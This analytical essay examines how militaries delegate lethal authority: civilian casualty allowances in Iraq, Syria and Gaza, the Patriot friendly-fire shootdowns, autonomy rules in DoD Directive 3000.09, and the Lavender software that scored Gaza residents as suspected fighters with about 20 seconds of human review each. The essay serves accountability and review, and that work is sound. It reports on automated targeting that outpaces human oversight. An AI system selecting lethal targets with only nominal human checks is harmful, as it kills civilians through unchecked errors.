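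Human Rights Watch counted 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders, a different set from the 50 or so strikes that went to Rumsfeld. None killed the intended person, and four that the organisation investigated killed 42 civilians. It found that the estimates had mostly worked well for planned targets. For the leadership strikes, however, a Defense Department source said that Central Command had not always made adequate estimates because it believed there was no time, and without an adequate estimate, a strike cannot be reliably checked against the threshold of 30.

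### Delegation in the war against the Islamic State

The limits varied widely in later wars. A retired officer told Military Times that the limit for some targets was as high as 26 civilian deaths during the American troop surge in Iraq that began in 2007, and nine during the surge in Afghanistan in 2010. Early in the war against the Islamic State, the United States approved strikes expected to kill civilians only in very limited cases. Soon after the bombing reached Syria in 2014, commanders had located seven headquarters buildings in Raqqa but did not bomb them because civilians were too close.

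In the autumn of 2015, the Pentagon gave the war's commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, more power to approve strikes that might kill civilians. Central Command had previously made the riskier decisions. Six unnamed defence officials described a sliding scale for how many civilian deaths were acceptable, depending on the target's value and location. In parts of Ramadi, the limit was 10 or more deaths. A limit could apply to an area as small as a city block and last only a few hours. The riskiest strikes still needed White House approval.

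Defense Daily reports that the casualty allowance for most targets was zero during much of the Obama administration, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. This seems inconsistent with the figures for Ramadi, but the usual limit could have been zero, with exceptions for particular blocks. Gersten, by then MacFarland's deputy for operations and intelligence, said the allowance also depended on the person targeted. He said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

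When Gersten needed a higher limit, he first asked MacFarland, who eventually told him to stop calling and go straight to Central Command. Gersten then woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, at night to ask for a limit of 15. According to Gersten, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. Gersten saw this as proper trust in a commander's judgement, and added that targeting discussions took hours when there was time. A reviewer could reasonably worry that escalation had become a formality, since Gersten could expect Austin to agree.

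Delegation went further in December 2016, when a change to the rules of engagement let MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, pass approval of certain strikes to lower levels, according to a military spokesman quoted by The Cipher Brief. The spokesman denied that this reflected a lower tolerance for civilian casualties. Even if the permitted number of casualties stayed the same, senior officers would have seen fewer strikes before they happened.

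### What replaced the cut-off value

The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". The next version of the collateral damage instruction, which is classified, dropped them.

Dropping the term did not necessarily remove the limits. The former practitioners write in Just Security that the power to approve a strike still depends on the tolerances for civilian casualties set in the rules of engagement. Marc Garlasco, a former American targeting specialist who advised the Dutch group PAX, thought a broader approach called civilian harm mitigation had replaced the value. Under this approach, forces train to protect civilians, track and investigate casualties, and use what they learn in later operations.

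The Pentagon launched a strategy to avoid civilian casualties in 2022. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that it called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

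The team working to reduce civilian harm at Central Command, which oversees the war with Iran, shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the programme against senior officers' advice, and the backlash may lead to a partial restoration, according to Rose and Allam (2026) in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

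The Pentagon has not published a replacement for the cut-off value, so a legislator who wants to know the current limits has to ask for the rules of engagement. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, must still report civilian casualties to Congress every year (Department of War, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the total for 2025, which excludes the boat strikes. An annual total does not show which deaths an officer had expected and accepted, or how senior that officer was.

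### Escalation trigger or licence

Defenders of casualty allowances say they determine who can approve a strike. Just Security gives the example of a strike expected to kill two civilians. The force must first consider whether those deaths would be excessive for this target. The number determines the rank of the approving officer only if the deaths would not be excessive. On this reading, which also appears in NATO's doctrine, an allowance of ten limits what a junior officer can approve but does not make ten deaths acceptable.

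Critics worry that an attack can fall within the limit and still be excessive. Ten expected civilian deaths might be excessive for an attack on a driver and lawful for an attack on someone about to order a massacre, but a limit of ten allows both. A tired officer, like the major at ten past three in the morning, may decide only by comparing the expected deaths with the limit.

Some of those most worried about civilian harm wanted to keep the numerical limits, so the disagreement is not simply between soldiers and human rights groups. Sarah Holewinski, a human rights advocate who had advised the chairman of the American joint chiefs, told Defense Daily that a limit forces commanders to discuss what level of harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, said strong evidence suggested that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians, though the article does not include that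 evidence. Garlasco thought the limit served little purpose because nobody could trust the casualty estimates.

Some military critics complained instead that the limits were too strict. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond the law and gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. In *The Danger of a Perfect Strike*, the Navy lawyer Neugroschel (2019) warned that restrictive limits effectively protect areas full of civilians from attack, which lets insurgents go on brutalising the people there. Both arguments are strongest when the limit is very low and approval to exceed it is slow, and weaker when one call at night is enough, as with Gersten and Austin.

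The history of an order's use can show which reading is right in practice, though its wording can't. A reviewer could ask how often officers refused or changed strikes that were within the allowance, and how often a higher rank turned down a strike above it. If several hundred strikes fell within the allowance and officers never stopped one, the allowance was probably working as a licence. The count should include proposals that staff dropped or redesigned before the final sign-off, as they apparently did in Iraq in 2003.

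It would also help to see how the estimates are distributed. If the limit is ten, and many estimates are nine or ten but hardly any are eleven or twelve, people are planning strikes or making estimates to stay within the limit. They may be choosing smaller bombs, as the limit is meant to encourage, or assumptions that produce lower estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts base the calculation on the weakest nearby building or assess each building separately, and acknowledge that the choice can change the estimate. They require analysts to be consistent and record their assumptions, so an inspector can check them.

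### Forty strikes a day

A limit on each strike does not limit the total number of deaths. Suppose an order allows up to 10 expected civilian deaths per strike and the force carries out 40 strikes a day. The force could then accept up to 400 expected deaths a day, or 12,000 over 30 days, without higher approval. If the estimates average one death per strike, the expected total is 40 a day, but it could rise to 400 without anyone senior having to agree.

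A daily cap can limit the total number of expected civilian deaths, which a limit on each strike does not. If the cap is 100 and the limit per strike is ten, officers reach the cap after ten strikes at the limit and must refer any further strike with an estimate above zero to a higher rank. If the average estimate is 2.5, 40 strikes fit under the cap. However, officers may use up the cap on minor targets before noon, and it resets the next day. The cap also doesn't determine whether the harm from any one strike would be excessive, so it can only supplement the limit on each strike.

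If the estimates are half the true figures, forty strikes at the limit would be expected to kill 800 people instead of 400, and a cap of 100 would let through 200. The officer would also sign some strikes that should be referred to someone else, because a strike that should have an estimate of 16 would appear on the screen as an 8.

A casualty limit tends to let through the strikes whose harm analysts have underestimated, even if their estimates are right on average. If ten strikes each have a true expectation of 12 deaths, and analysts estimate 8 deaths for half of them and 16 for the other half, the average estimate is correct. But under a limit between 8 and 16, the five strikes estimated at 8 go ahead without referral. Their estimates total 40 deaths, when the true expectation is 60.

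The factor of two is invented, and the real error may be smaller or larger. Garlasco told Defense Daily that the United States never checked its predictions against actual deaths, because it had stopped ground investigations in 2015. When he worked on targeting for Iraq in 2003, his team used old census figures. A Pentagon spokesman replied that measuring the effect of one estimation tool was generally not practical, because so many other things affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had compared casualty rates in Syria and Afghanistan, disagreed, saying that predictions and outcomes did differ. A Joint Staff study recommended checks against real-world data in 2010, and a study that Lewis co-wrote did so again in 2018, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. Defense Daily also notes that if some estimates turned out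 to be too high, correcting them would give commanders more freedom to act.

The label on a target can also raise the limit. Gersten's values depended on the target's rank, as Israel's allowances in Gaza reportedly did. If the order allows 30 expected civilian deaths for a "commander" and 10 for anyone else, labeling four of the day's 40 targets as commanders raises the total allowed that day from 400 to 480, assuming no cap on the total.

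| Arrangement for 40 strikes | Highest total of estimates without referral | Expected deaths if estimates are half the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance of 10 for every target | 400 | 800 |
| Allowance of 10, but 30 for four "commanders" | 480 | 960 |
| Either of these with a daily cap of 100 | 100 | 200 |

The effect on a single strike is greater. If the estimate is 25 civilian deaths, a strike on a militia driver needs approval from a higher-ranking officer. If somebody changes the driver's label to "commander", the officer on duty can approve it, even though the target and the people in the house are the same. If software assigns the label, it also in effect sets the allowance, so the order should state what proof of rank is necessary and who may change a label. A change that raises the limit should need approval from someone who could have approved the higher number without it.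 Otherwise a major could approve a strike on a driver that is likely to kill 50 people, and the log would list a commander, an estimate of 25 and a limit of 30.

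## Checking the engagement envelope: where and when a weapon may fire without a further order

Under a casualty allowance, an officer still signs for each strike. An engagement envelope can remove that signature, because the weapon or its crew selects targets within the approved limits. After a bad strike, an inspector may find no approval for that particular attack, and then has to examine the limits, who set them, and what people could still have done once the weapon was on.

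### What is left when a missile is seconds away

Armed forces accept this arrangement most readily for defence against missiles, because there is often no time to wait for a further order. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds. If a ship's crew first detects it six kilometres away and spends ten seconds discussing it, the missile will have covered half the distance. Many warships therefore carry close-in weapons as a last defence. The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) includes Russia's AK-630M, a rapid-fire gun, among these weapons.

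In an automatic mode, such a weapon tracks and fires at incoming objects that fit its settings. The crew decides beforehand when to switch the mode on, which directions the weapon may fire in, and what speed, height and course make an object a threat. Once the mode is on, the crew can do little except stop the weapon.

The American Patriot, a land-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, works similarly. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, explains that in semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who freezes or hesitates therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but allows one in automatic mode.

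A person who has to authorise each shot may still have very little to go on. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, describe how an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. The crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. It is unclear which mode the crew was using. Iran said the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, which suggests manual operation, because the software would probably not have confused two things that fly so differently. If so, someone did decide to fire at this particular aircraft, but mostly because of a warning received before it appeared.

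### The Tornado

Patriot batteries deployed to stop ballistic missiles shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft but were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. This permission was an engagement envelope with one target type.

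Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes what followed. A Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent a "friend or foe" signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

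The first problem was the classification rule. The Patriot's computer recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its identification signal. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

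The crew had followed its rules of engagement, but the inquiry found those rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft once the computer had misclassified it. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

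This crew also had less information than it should have. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. It had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's equipment for the encrypted signal was working, but the Tornado's own equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Tornado's crew had to know about the fault to use the procedures for an aircraft in that condition.

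US Central Command also found that the crew had kept to its rules. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its officials attribute the misidentification to failed equipment on the aircraft. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules. The British account is more useful to a reviewer because equipment will occasionally fail. An envelope that treats silence as evidence of hostility therefore needs some other way to recognise a friend. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) makes this a basic requirement for any such missile system.

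### The F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, batteries had to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

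With the launchers on standby, an order to prepare was in effect an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Each launch followed a human action, so a record of only the last action would suggest that people were in control. Official policy required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

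### Findings and remedies

The Patriots did their main job well. According to the Defense Science Board, they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

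Bode and Watts give a different ratio, the share of engagements that hit allied aircraft, which was two of the Patriot's 11, or 18 per cent. A reviewer needs both ratios because a manufacturer could truthfully report that the system almost never misidentified a friendly aircraft, even though nearly one in five of its engagements hit one.

As an immediate remedy, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew their engagement authority, even for self-defence. A battery then needed specific authorisation for each engagement, which could take too long against a ballistic missile. Hawley says this effectively put the Patriot out of action, and that luckily no more missiles came. The Air Force still held engagement authority for all Patriot launches when he wrote in 2017.

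Other remedies addressed particular causes. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, repairs to the encrypted identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted a check of every aircraft's identification signal after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. The US Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

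Training changed less. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had weakened. Hawley writes that the Army did not lengthen training substantially afterwards, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

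He does not want a person to approve every shot, because operators who try to control each engagement may be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. But he considers people very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

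### Firing back at artillery

Artillery crews are similarly short of time in counterfire, which is fire at the enemy's guns and rocket launchers, because these may move away within minutes of shooting. Commanders therefore issue attack guidance beforehand that specifies the fire command for each type of target. It might prescribe 12 rockets for an enemy launcher, for example.

In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), the National Guard artillery officer Megan Ezekannagha considers three American systems that could help apply such guidance by processing data and recommending attacks. None fires by itself. Enemy artillery is an unusually clear category because it is always a military objective, but its location is less certain. If a launcher fires from a schoolyard and drives off, the guidance still prescribes 12 rockets, which would land on the school.

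Ezekannagha distinguishes reactive counterfire, which answers an attack in progress, from strikes on artillery when staff have time to plan. The law allows units to act on less complete information in the first case and calls for more checking in the second. A reviewer should therefore find out whether units use guidance written for emergencies when they have an hour to plan.

Ezekannagha also proposes testing who is deciding by checking whether operators can change or override the software's fire command. If they cannot, the system is in effect making the legal judgement, even if a person formally authorises the attack. Crews should be able to edit the command and know enough to do so, and units should regularly check that the stored guidance is current. Standing procedures should specify who may approve changes to no-strike lists and to the settings for estimating civilian harm. In the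 schoolyard case, an officer who could only accept or reject the 12 rockets would have less control than one who could also reduce the number, move the aim point or wait.

### Kill boxes and loitering weapons

A kill box is a marked block of ground, with the airspace above it, in which forces may attack without coordinating each attack with the headquarters that established it. Despite the name, not everything inside is a target. Pilots must still identify what they are attacking and follow the rules of engagement. A reviewer should check that crews understood this, and that somebody closes the box when friendly troops or fleeing civilians enter it.

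Some loitering weapons identify targets themselves, as the Harpy does with radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a newer example, the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without a radio link, so nobody could call it back.

How much a person decides depends on the operating procedure as well as the hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to engage each target. A new procedure could remove that decision without any change to the drone, and a legislator who approved the purchase might never hear about it.

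### The same envelope at sea and in a town

The Patriot's automatic mode shows what can happen when an engagement envelope is moved to a different setting. Hawley learned from an engineer that the mode's control logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system designed to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and harder to tell apart. The Army first advised against using the automatic mode but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

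The same can happen with an order. Suppose an order lets a munition search a square ten kilometres on each side for two hours and attack one object that matches a stored profile. The square could be open sea, with the profile of a missile boat, or a town, with the profile of a rocket truck. Assume that one in 1,000 civilian boats or vehicles would wrongly match, and that these errors are independent.

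| Where and how long | Civilian boats or vehicles in the square | Chance that at least one wrongly matches |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea, two hours | 2 | 0.2 per cent |
| Town, 15 minutes | 250 | 22 per cent |
| Town, two hours | 2,000 | 86 per cent |

The figures are invented, but they show why an error rate measured in trials at sea could badly mislead someone approving the same order for a town. Shortening the period helps because fewer vehicles pass through and the situation has less time to change from the one the commander knew about.

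The number of permitted attacks limits how much damage false matches can do. A single munition can attack at most one wrong vehicle, but 20 munitions sharing the order could attack every vehicle in the town that wrongly matches, which would be two on average. An operator who can see each match and call off the attack reduces the risk further. If the operator catches nine in ten errors, the average falls from two mistaken attacks to 0.2. The operator needs a working link, a usable picture and enough time to do this, and buildings or jamming may interfere with all three.

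Civilians can be present on or above open water, however. In July 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. A reviewer should therefore ask what traffic is actually in the area at the hours in question.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts them by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets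 that an operator has selected.

A "specific group" might be a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at such a formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. If they may, approving one group becomes close to approving any tank in the area, and the drones have to identify which tanks belonged to the original formation.

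The directive makes an exception for urgent defence. The Department of Defense's 2012 version allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people to stop sudden or massed attacks on crewed bases, ships and vehicles. The 2023 version keeps this exception and exempts these weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode seems to qualify, so the exception does not guarantee that supervision will work. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

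Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under the definition, because it does not engage anything. If the major in the invented order signs for the van and an aircraft drops a guided bomb on it, the directive treats the major as having selected the target, even though software picked out the van and the major spent four seconds on it. Hidden delegation can therefore occur without an autonomous weapon.

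*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement by American diplomats that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a system's recommendations exercises little or no judgement. The statement adds that automation can itself put human judgement into effect. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define the phrase. The wording may change because the White House ordered an update in 2026 and Congress is working on its own rules, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports.

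### Can an instruction carry responsibility forward?

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that a commander might be responsible for an attack that nobody approved at the time, if automation can carry out a person's judgement. A responsible decision-maker must be free to decide, know the circumstances and be able to act on that knowledge. Few people can meet these conditions in ten seconds, and careful thought cannot be sped up. Devitt therefore proposes that commanders think beforehand and record their decisions in an "advance control directive", a kind of contract that sets out what a system may and may not do while nobody can intervene.

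Besides signing a form, commanders would need to work with the system in trials and simulations, slowing down fast engagements to examine each decision. They would also consult experts and learn how the system reaches its decisions and when it stops. A commander who received only part of the relevant information would not be fully responsible for the result.

The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because choices near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions that people can plan for, and will not change their minds about what was agreed.

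Suppose a commander on an anchored warship authorises its guns to fire automatically, from dusk until dawn, at any small boat approaching within two kilometres at more than 25 knots. The commander has rehearsed attacks by speedboats and encounters with fishing boats, which are slower. At two in the morning a ferry catches fire on the far side of the warship, and a dozen speedboats set out from the harbour to rescue the passengers. The speedboats fit the description exactly, so the danger is that the guns will fire on the rescuers as authorised.

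Under Devitt's conditions, the commander is responsible if a rescue of this kind was foreseeable and the instructions ignored it, or if a lookout reported the fire and the commander left the guns in automatic mode. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen or noticed the rescue, the commander may not be to blame, in which case the instruction has not made the commander responsible for the attack. The instruction could require the guns to hold fire when more than three boats approach at once, although a real attack might also come in a group. It could also name an officer to watch the harbour and switch the guns off if anything unusual happens. That officer would have to be awake, have a view of the harbour and be able to reach the switch before the first boat crossed the two-kilometre line.

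## Gaza from October 2023: category, allowance and machine sorting together

In Israel's air campaign in Gaza, officers approved individual strikes, unlike the crew of a missile battery in automatic mode. But an order had already widened the category of people they could attack and raised the number of civilians they could put at risk. By several accounts, software then picked out the members of the category. Most public information comes from journalists who interviewed soldiers and read military records, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute much of it.

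### The order of 7 October

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostage. At 1 p.m. that day, while attackers were still inside Israel, Israel's military leadership issued an order that The New York Times made public in December 2024. According to Ynetnews's summary of the newspaper's findings, the order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of targets in Gaza, including low-ranking fighters whom Israel had not prioritised in earlier wars. An officer could approve a strike that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

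In earlier rounds of fighting, officers had approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. The Jerusalem Post reports that they could sometimes risk five civilian deaths and, rarely, ten. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the new order let the military attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. A limit of five would have barred an officer from bombing a junior fighter's house with nine relatives in it, but a limit of 20 allowed the strike even if eleven neighbours were there too.

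A senior officer told The New York Times that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and feared that Hezbollah would also invade from Lebanon. It wanted thousands of strikes in a short time, more than senior commanders could approve one by one. These are reasonable grounds for delegating engagement authority, but weaker grounds for quadrupling the usual upper limit on civilian deaths or treating a foot soldier asleep at home as an urgent target, although the leadership may have wanted to weaken Hamas before sending in ground troops.

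Politicians were also pressing for more strikes. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. If the account is accurate, the approval process was then limiting the bombing. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

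### A daily limit that lasted two days

At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, a second order limited the number of civilians that all strikes together could put at risk to 500 a day. The military removed this limit two days later but kept the allowance of 20 civilians per strike. Israeli sources told The New York Times that the daily limit had been a precaution to restrict the number of strikes each day. Michael Schmitt, the legal scholar who wrote *On Target* with Widmar, thought mid-level officers might have read the limit as a quota.

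The limit could have mattered a lot at the pace of those first days. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* cites air force announcements that add up to 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. If officers had expected an average of one civilian death per target, they would have reached the limit of 500 in about 14 hours. The true average is unknown, and some targets may have been empty. Once the limit was gone, the twenty-sixth strike of the day with an estimate of 20 civilian deaths needed no higher approval than the first.

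The military tightened the rules from November 2023 and halved the allowance for low-level targets, according to Reuters' summary, though the rules remained far looser than before the war.

### Strikes expected to kill more than 100

Officers had to get higher approval for strikes above the allowance. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved attacks on Hamas leaders that they knew could endanger more than 100 civilians. By comparison, in the American war against the Islamic State, Gersten had needed a four-star general's consent for a strike that could endanger 15.

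+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham published jointly with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, cites anonymous intelligence officers on two attacks against commanders. One officer, called B., said staff knew that an attack on a battalion commander on 2 December 2023 would kill over 100 civilians. Another said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October, although it had only an imprecise location for him. A paramedic at the scene of that attack counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day, and residents kept digging for five days.

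A third officer recalled a calculation that set the acceptable number of civilian deaths by the target's rank. If senior commanders used such a scale, referring a strike to them may have replaced one fixed limit with a higher one without anyone weighing the particular case. The officer's remark doesn't show how strictly commanders followed the scale.

### Estimating who was in the house

Applying the allowance depended on a forecast of how many people were at risk. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence had often watched a particular building before an attack. The New York Times found that the military now frequently relied on a simple statistical model, which estimated the number of people at risk mainly from mobile phone activity across a wide area.

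Human Rights Watch (2024) may have found some of the data behind such estimates. In May 2024 its researchers discovered data that the military had left, apparently by mistake, in the source code of a public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures for each, consistent with a ten-year-old census, along with information about people's movements. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but it resembled a map that officers had shown to reporters, which had 620 sections coloured according to how many residents had left.

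Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so an average block held some 3,700. Figures for an area that size can show that a district is emptying, but not who is in one house. If old records list 16 people in a building and phone activity suggests that three-quarters of the block's residents have gone, the estimate is four. But if the family has stayed and taken in 14 relatives, 30 people are inside. An officer would compare four with the limit of 20 and sign, although 30 people would require a senior commander's approval. The model could also count people as absent because their phones were dead, and Israel had cut Gaza's electricity supply.

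In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (RUSI, 2024), Noah Sylvia saw no reason to doubt the accuracy of the estimates, given how much intelligence Israel had. The paper came out before The New York Times described the phone model. B. told +972 Magazine that in the first week, officers hardly counted the people in each house because they could not tell who was at home.

Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, which draws on public reports, covers 606 incidents from 7 to 31 October 2023, in which at least 5,139 civilians died. At least ten civilians died in each of 195 incidents. At least 20 died in each of 65 incidents, which together account for 2,146 deaths, about two-fifths of the total. The New York Times used Airwars' data to count 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. According to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*,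 that was almost five times the number in any comparable period Airwars had documented.

These are counts of actual deaths, but the allowance limited expected deaths. If a strike killed 25 people, a senior commander may have accepted that number, or a junior one may have approved the strike based on an estimate of six. Nearly two-thirds of the lethal incidents killed fewer than ten civilians, so officers were evidently not using the full allowance every time. But over nine in ten of the women and children in Airwars' records died in residential buildings, which fits the reports that the military was attacking people at home.

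### Lavender

When the military decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, it had to identify them. B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. For a senior commander, intelligence staff used to go through a long process they called incrimination, in which they cross-checked the evidence of the person's role, found the address and established when the person was at home. A legal adviser then signed off on the decision, according to officers who described the process in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Staff could do this for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands.

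According to six intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham, the army used a program called Lavender. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Analysts supplied data on known members, and the software searched for people with similar characteristics. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

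Human Rights Watch believes that a Unit 8200 officer was describing Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, in a February 2023 lecture. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, uses examples of people already labelled as members and a much larger group of unlabelled people. Errors are difficult to measure because a high score for an unlabelled person could be a discovery or a mistake, and somebody has to investigate a sample by hand to find out which.

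About two weeks into the war, Unit 8200 reportedly checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a person's score. At its peak, Lavender marked some 37,000 people. If the same rate held for all of them, about 3,700 would not have been affiliated with Hamas.

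The error rate may have been higher when the list was longest. B. said that the number of people on it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". On days when targets ran out, officers attacked people with lower scores, and the software began to list police and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of Hamas members included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

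The size of the list also gives reason to doubt the 10 per cent error rate. The Guardian reports that American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's armed wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. At that error rate, the list of 37,000 would contain 33,300 genuine fighters, more than the entire force. Islamic Jihad's members could explain the difference, or the estimates may have been too low. Otherwise, more than one in ten of the people on the list did not belong there.

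### Twenty seconds

The sources said that before a strike on a junior target, the only required identity check was to confirm that the target was male, for example from his voice on the phone. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice probably meant an error. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check of the expected civilian harm followed.

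The voice check could catch a phone that a fighter had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that such cases accounted for most of the mistakes. They may not have shown up in the sample of several hundred, because the software may have identified the fighter correctly even though someone else had his phone and was bombed instead.

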